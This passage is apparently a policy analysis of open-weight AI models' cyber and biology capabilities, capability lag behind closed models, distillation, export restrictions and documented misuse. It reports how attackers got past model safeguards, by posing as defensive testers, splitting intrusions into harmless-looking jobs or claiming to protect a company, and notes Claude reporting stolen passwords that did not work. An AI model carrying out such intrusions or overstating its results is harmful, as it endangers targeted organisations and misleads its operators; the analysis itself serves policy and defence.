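Open models do better on short tasks than on long attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking codes. The tasks ranged from ones for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with ten or more years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5.

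In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work even when it was new. AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because one step is beyond their skill or because they lose track of a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a person with some training could supply a missing plan, but would need much more expertise to supply a missing exploit.

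Open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help if each had some small chance of success, but not if the model always stalls at the same step. Repeated failures would also give a real company more chances to notice the attack. These costs are estimates, because AISI ran the open models through other providers.

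### The harder networks of December 2026

AISI has since built harder networks and tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on them. Moonshot published the model's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level on the new networks. Mythos 5 is one of the two closed models that the US government in June ordered Anthropic to withhold from foreigners.

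The easiest of the new networks, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has antivirus software, and the designers disabled the weaker ways of logging in, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

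There were too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results do support AISI's description of the two as comparable. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to modify it or get around its safeguards.

OpenAI's newest closed models went further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the Zero Energy network in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't build in an attack route, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

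A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, nobody was defending the network, and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. The time and cost are therefore poor guides to those of a real attack. Still, the result weakens a claim by Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote earlier in 2026 that AI exploits existing gaps at greater scale but doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. That may still be true of open models, but it looks doubtful for the best closed models when they run without safeguards.

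Open models were therefore still behind in December, but they were much more capable than in July. For a company deciding how much to spend on security, that capability matters more than how far behind they are, because a criminal doesn't need the best model to get into a badly run network. AISI's results suggest that a free one is sometimes enough.

### Trials with people in biology

A model can do much of a cyberattack itself, but making a biological weapon requires physical work in a laboratory. A model's good answers to exam questions are therefore weak evidence of biological danger, and trials with people are more informative.

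In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer questions about the stages of making a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Later models are far more capable, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

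Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports a larger effect. In the trial it describes, people who used Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. But each group had only eight to ten members, and graders scored written plans, which someone could produce without being able to carry out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a larger trial, this one in a laboratory, in which 153 novices attempted a set of tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the control group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. In a pooled estimate, their chance of success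 on a typical task was 1.4 times the control group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Of the three, this study provides the best evidence that models from 2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because only about nine people finished the whole sequence. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist stuck on one step might benefit more.

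All three trials used closed models. An open model of equal ability would presumably help at least as much, since its user could remove any refusals. The results therefore give some idea of what to expect when open models catch up. But the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by December 2026, and no comparable trial seems to have tested an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

There is better evidence about which questions open models will answer. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would count as compliance but could waste months of a would-be attacker's time.

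### Testing the worst case before release

Testing an open model as its developer ships it can understate the danger, because users can train it further. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled adversary could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

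They deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. For biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyber, they trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the results with other models:

- The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas.
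- Compared with open models already available, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do.

OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release the models.

The comparison with other open models matters more for the decision to release, because anyone could already download those models. A model weaker than o3 might still do more harm than o3 if nobody can monitor its use, so the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks.

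A test before release can also only estimate the worst case at that time. OpenAI has expert staff and ample computing power, and few attackers could match its effort in 2025. But the weights stay public, and several years later people may find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. A developer still learns much more from such a test than from checking whether the model refuses harmful requests.

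The 2026 assessments of Chinese models didn't go this far. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but left its trained refusals in place, and Faisal reports that AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's hosted service. AISI also said it had probably slightly underestimated the open models in its July tests because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. A licensing office that wanted to know what a published model could do once modified would need something closer to OpenAI's method, and staff who can do that work in weeks for every model the office covers.

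### Whether filtering the training data lasts

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Even with those safeguards intact, a model may help with an attack if the request doesn't mention one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Legitimate security researchers also build exploits, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them.

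Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training, and they did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

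The researchers found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look up information missing from its training data. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) described the decision as a response to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training expanded. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded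 for success. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test, in which a model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

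Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. AISI's December results support the same conclusion, since they come from the model with the security data removed. The most likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge of a particular pathogen may be easier to separate from a model's other knowledge. If so, filtering training data is a more promising safeguard for biology than for cyber, though the evidence for biology comes from much smaller models. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by training the model on security data.

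Moonshot says an open release shouldn't extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. AISI's results offer some independent support for Moonshot's claim, because Mythos 5 came out more than four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so it's hard to count that level of capability as already public before Moonshot made something comparable available to everyone else.

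### How each side reads the same numbers

Supporters of restriction can point to how much the best open models improved in five months. In July the best one completed one attack in ten on a weakly defended network with a planted route. In December its successor got through a better-protected network three times in ten, for about $42 each time, and refused nothing. Supporters would add that by the time anyone can prove such a model caused a serious attack, its weights will already be on thousands of machines.

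An opponent of restrictions can reply that none of these tests included a defender, and that the best closed models were ahead in all of them. Open models can also help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, so developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all.

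The benchmarks measure how well a model attacks, not how quickly a hospital can use the same model to repair its systems, so they can't settle that argument. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's point is stronger for software makers, who can fix a flaw once for all their customers. Testers could learn more by running the same attacks against a defended network, with attackers and defenders both using an open model.

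It is harder to argue from these results for an American export rule, because Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are all Chinese and a US licence requirement would not have kept any of them off the internet. The only American open model in these results, gpt-oss, came out in 2025, and its developer found that it added little to what people could already download. A supporter could still want the rule for future American models that would be better than anything China has published. To make that case, they would need worst-case tests comparing such a model with the best Chinese one available on the day of release, and nobody appears to have published any for 2026.

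## Whether one country's restriction removes a capability from the world

An American export rule on open weights would deny people a capability only until someone outside the United States published an equivalent model. For most American open models in late 2026, that would probably mean little or no delay, because the best open models are Chinese. The delay could be longer if an American laboratory wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. Open models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to catch up with those, so blocking the release might keep a model of that quality off public sites for about that long.

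### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure of capability lag is how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model then available wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

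That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times, and treats an open model as level with an older one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under this generous rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, would probably count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 and Gemini 3 Pro about 153, and their margins of error overlap heavily. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

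In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models on its own cyber tasks. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The 2026 range is wide partly because open models do better on short tasks than on long attacks.

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A one-line summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months, as of October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent analysis, measures each open model's lag behind the first closed model with an equal or higher score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

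| Estimate | What it measures | Open models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

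These figures don't clearly show whether open models lag closed ones more in hacking than in other areas. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models on cyber than overall, while Epoch's numbers suggest the opposite. The trend is also unclear, because Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly between 2025 and 2026 while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank.

Most of the known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Epoch's estimate also leaves out models that closed laboratories haven't released. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores.

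Policymakers also need a different number from the one these studies report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the laggard will take to reach where the leader is now). Only the forward-looking gap shows how long a hospital has before criminals can download a model as good as today's best closed one, and nobody can measure it in advance. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

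In one case we now know the answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, came out roughly five months after it. The backward-looking estimates turned out to be a decent guide. (An earlier closed model may have reached the same level before June, in which case the true lag was longer.)

Comparisons across different skills can mislead. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks ten weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Kimi K3 was still well behind on cyber tests, so its release didn't contradict Amodei.

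### Where American open models rank

An export rule would cover only American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also lists Poolside and Reflection among American startups working on open weights.

In Epoch's data from May 2026, the American open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. The gap between the two open models was therefore larger than the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro. This comparison is somewhat unfair to American developers, since gpt-oss-120b was eight months older than Kimi K2.6 and Epoch's list had no score for Gemma 4. But later rankings also put Chinese models first among open models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model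 when it came out in June, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cyber index in October. These rankings don't show how far behind the newest American open models are, and Meta's planned release could change the order.

If the United States had blocked gpt-oss in August 2025, a model with similar general ability would still have been available. DeepSeek had published an updated version of its R1 model ten weeks earlier, and it scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on Epoch's index, though well within the margin of error. But someone with a single server might not have been able to use R1 instead, because it has 671 billion parameters to gpt-oss's roughly 120 billion and needs much more hardware.

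A rule with the Diffusion Rule's threshold would not have covered gpt-oss. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 operations to train the larger version, a twentieth of the rule's threshold of 10^26. To restrict the open models that American companies have published, officials would have to set a much lower threshold or use a test of capability.

The national origin of a model is also becoming less clear. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Nvidia has published a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Brookings calls this version Nvidia's model, though it explains that Z.ai made the original. An export rule might require Nvidia to get a licence for its copy, but Z.ai's original would stay online.

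### What the OpenRouter figures measure

According to a widely cited statistic, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter to about 61% among its top models. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. If the statistic is right, many developers already treat Chinese models as acceptable substitutes.

The low starting figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year to November. These are shares of all tokens on the platform, whereas the 61% is a share among the top models only, so the figures don't form a single series.

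Chinese models carried more than 60% of traffic across the whole of OpenRouter in August 2026, according to *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026). That figure includes all Chinese models, while the 1.2% includes only open ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for American companies in July, and another estimate of 63%, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The rise is real and very large, although "from under 2% to 61%" is the wrong way to express it.

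The weekly shares also fluctuate. Sinolytics, a consultancy, attributes a rise of about 150% in weekly tokens to free offers of two models, one of them Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Tokens also count the same whether the model is cheap or expensive. Sinolytics lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. At those prices, a customer who bought 60 million output tokens from DeepSeek and 40 million from Anthropic would get 60% of the tokens from the Chinese model but spend less than 2% of the money on it.

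Aubakirova and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models. Its data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs downloaded weights at home, and it presumably attracts developers who shop around on price.

The data do show that such developers switch quickly. New open models often gained a significant share within weeks of release, and MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in a quarter. If the US government withheld an American open model and a Chinese equivalent already existed, these users would lose very little time. A hospital that has to test a model before using it would take longer, and the data don't show how quickly criminals would switch.

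### Distillation of hosted models

An export rule on weights would not prevent people from distilling a hosted model, which is one of the main ways of making a substitute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

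American agencies think Chinese companies now use distillation on a vastly larger scale. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described billions of tokens across millions of requests. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop, a security news site.

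Those numbers measure how much the companies took but not how much it improved their models. One US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

Beren (2026) is more sceptical in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models itself. He argues that the copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. He also thinks Chinese laboratories could pay human experts in China for similar material, but distil because it is far cheaper and less trouble.

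The investment firm behind Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* takes a position in between. It credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong base models, but says distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a good model and a nearly leading one. Amodei makes a similar claim in Anthropic's July statement, where he says distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but not level with it. (Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has an interest here.)

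These views conflict less than they seem to. Distillation could account for a small part of a Chinese model's capabilities and still shorten its lag from ten months to four. People also use the word to mean different things. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most of what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, a very common practice.

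Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, suggested in a memo that distilled models may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that the best open models are now strong enough to distil from, so a laboratory doesn't always need Claude or GPT. Even if Anthropic caught every fraudulent account, Alibaba could still learn from Moonshot's published weights, though it would have a harder time learning skills that no open model has yet.

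Publishing an American model's weights would help foreign laboratories more than hosting the model does, because they could run and modify it themselves. This is a fair argument against publishing a model as capable as the best closed models, but a much weaker one against publishing a model that is less capable than what Chinese laboratories already have.

### Chips

Access to chips limits Chinese laboratories more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Amodei considers chip controls the most efficient measure available because they hold back China's secret models as well as its published ones.

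Chinese laboratories have followed closely despite the shortage. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Matching an existing model presumably takes less compute than building the first one, with or without distillation. So chip controls may do more to keep China from taking the lead than to stop it from publishing a substitute some months later.

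### Who can run the largest models

Supporters of restriction can point out that running a published model takes a lot of hardware. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even with heavy compression, to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes holds about 2% of that, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

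The chips needed to run the largest open models make those models less useful to amateurs. This also weakens the case for restricting them, since a restriction is most likely to stop amateurs. A criminal group with money can rent the chips, although renting leaves a trail and gives the cloud company a chance to notice, which provides some security.

The hardware barrier also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a new capability reaches well-funded users of open weights after about half a year and people with gaming computers after about a year. Several Chinese developers make small models, so an American rule could not lengthen the wait for people with gaming computers.

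### A four-month delay, worked through

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on January 1 that is as good as the best closed models, and wants to publish its weights. The government refuses a licence, so the laboratory sells hosted access instead. On May 1 a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

| Who | What they lack from January to April | What changes in May |
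|---|---|---|
| American software company | A copy to modify freely, unless the laboratory supplies one privately | It can download the Chinese model |
| Hospital in Brazil that can't send records abroad | Any model this good | It can start testing the Chinese one |
| US agency barred from using Chinese models | A public copy, though it may get a private one | Nothing |
| Criminal group with rented chips | A copy without filters or monitoring | It has one for good |
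| State with its own strong closed model | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Amateur with a gaming computer | Nothing they could have run | Nothing until a smaller version appears |

The refusal delays the criminal group by four months. Whether the delay is useful depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Those with access can use the hosted model. A browser maker could search its code for flaws in January and ship the fixes by March, but a hospital with old machines that nobody can patch may be just as exposed in May as it was in January. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models. The four-month delay here is shorter than the 24-week head start in Landolt and colleagues' simulations.

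The Brazilian hospital also waits four months. If it needs two months to test and install a model, it gets a working system in July instead of March.

If the government applied the same rule to every later model, and a Chinese equivalent always followed four months behind, the delays would not accumulate. People who depend on open weights would stay four months behind where they would otherwise have been, and each new capability would give defenders another four months. This is the strongest argument for a standing rule. It also partly answers *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), which argues that governments can no longer reserve AI's offensive cyber capabilities for well-meaning users. That is true of capabilities open models already have, but each advance by a closed model opens a new gap.

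If the Chinese equivalent had come out in December, before the American model was ready, the refusal would not have delayed the criminals. Only those who can't or won't use Chinese models, such as the US agency, would still be without the capability. Most American open models so far look more like this second case than the first.

The example also assumes that the refusal doesn't affect the Chinese laboratory's schedule. If that laboratory relies on distillation, the hosted model helps it reach its May release. If it would have built directly on the American weights, withholding them might push the release back to June or July.

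### If Washington and Beijing both restricted release

A joint restriction would be much stronger, because American and Chinese laboratories make most of the best open models. If Beijing had also blocked the release in May, and the best developer elsewhere had needed another year (a figure invented for this example), the criminal group would have waited 16 months instead of four. France's Mistral also publishes open models, but it's unclear how long it or anyone else would take to match the leading Chinese ones.

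A laboratory in a third country wouldn't have to start from scratch, though, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are already public and the laboratory could train them further or distil from them. An agreement made in 2027 would therefore do less than one made before these models came out, and each release in the meantime would weaken it further.

Amodei thinks some cooperation is possible. He says the mandatory safety tests he proposes would have to be global to work, and argues that preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is also in China's interest. China's October rules would at least let Beijing learn about a release before it happens.

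American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to the US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. That is discouraging, but distillation is a bad test of whether the two governments could agree about pathogens, because China gains from distillation and neither country gains from a pandemic. Beijing would also give up less under an agreement limited to biology than under a general one, since it could go on publishing models that are good at programming and office work.

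The supply of Chinese models could shrink without any agreement. Interconnects expects that China's open-weight laboratories will have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. If that happens, foreign substitutes for American models will take longer to appear, so an American export rule would delay people's access to a capability for longer than it would today.

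## Recorded uses by attackers, armed forces and defenders

The best-documented AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026 used closed models, partly because the companies hosting them can see misuse and publish reports about it. Most documented attacks with open-weight models used Chinese ones, which an American export rule would not cover. Researchers linked to China's armed forces experimented with Meta's Llama in 2023, but the armed forces have since turned to Chinese models. The clearest account of an open-weight model helping defenders also involves a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

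### Closed models in espionage and crime

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

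The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. But Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

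Claude's safeguards failed here, but Anthropic could ban the accounts and notify the victims because it ran the model. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the evidence comes from one company's report on misuse of its own product, and that nobody has independently verified the intrusions.

Other attackers have since adopted similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group with apparent links to the Russian state that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products could not. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole access keys for AI services from their victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

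None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which suggests that an open model some months behind the best closed ones would be good enough for a lot of hacking. An essay in Lawfare argues that a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. That seems plausible, because open models have come close to Opus on short cyber tasks. But the essay also says that the closed models gave him very little pushback, so he had no pressing reason to switch.

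### Attacks with open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published an unusually detailed account of an attacker using an open-weight model. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai connected DeepSeek to an agent program and sent it orders over Telegram. In one session in May 2026, the agent picked a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and the exploit failed there because of how the owner had configured it.

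The agent then compared other products by itself and chose n8n, an automation tool running on about 25,000 exposed systems in China. It sampled roughly 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. It couldn't break into those either, because their web forms required a login.

The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still thinks the agent came close to succeeding, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to the same attacks.

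The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own hosted service, so this case doesn't show what happens when someone runs a model privately. DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the requests and closed the account, and the attack would have worked the same way if DeepSeek had never published its weights. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests from an account it believes belonged to the same campaign, and had disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings. Unit 42 suspects that such controls pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. That may be true of OpenAI's controls, but the logs show that the hacker used Claude for little more than testing a connection.

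Other reports give less detail. According to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine work to AI. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and the increase may have other causes. The attack on South Korean banks that two House committees described also reportedly involved DeepSeek.

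Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that soon after GLM-5.2 was released, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some had only to say that they wanted to protect their company from attacks. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots from each other could now build their own.

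However, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forum posts, also said that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real attacks wasn't very good. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* found that attackers' adoption of self-hosted open models was growing but still limited in practice. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* likewise describes more individuals running automated tools locally instead of relying on underground services.

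There is also a good deal of evidence that criminals still want closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service marketed as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Another Google report describes a professional trade in anonymous premium access to hosted models. Criminals would have less reason to pay for that access if a free download worked as well. Closed models may suit their purposes better, the hardware for a large open model may be too much trouble, or both.

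### Why a low count is weak evidence

A company that hosts a closed model can search its own records for misuse, but nobody has comparable records for models that people run on their own machines. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 criminals use hosted closed models and another 100 run models privately. If providers catch and report 20 of the first group, and outside researchers happen to find one of the second, published cases involving closed models will outnumber the others by 20 to one. The count would be much the same if private use were half or twice as common.

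Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware, while 6.5% used it to help move through networks they had already entered. It also says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If so, the banned accounts would underrepresent the most careful attackers as well as those who use other models. The case studies in Anthropic's September report don't show how common each kind of attack is, because the company picked the most notable ones.

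OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such work, which suggested that Chinese police had eventually launched the operation. Without those reports, OpenAI would have known about the refusal but not about what happened outside its service.

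Outside researchers often depend on attackers' mistakes for evidence of how they used AI. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai hacker's records because the AI agent, when asked to share a file, had put the hacker's entire home directory online. Check Point's researchers first thought a coordinated team had built VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware. They learned that one person had built it with a commercial AI tool only because that person also made a mistake. If experts can examine finished malware and miss that AI was involved, they are unlikely to be able to tell from it whether the model was open.

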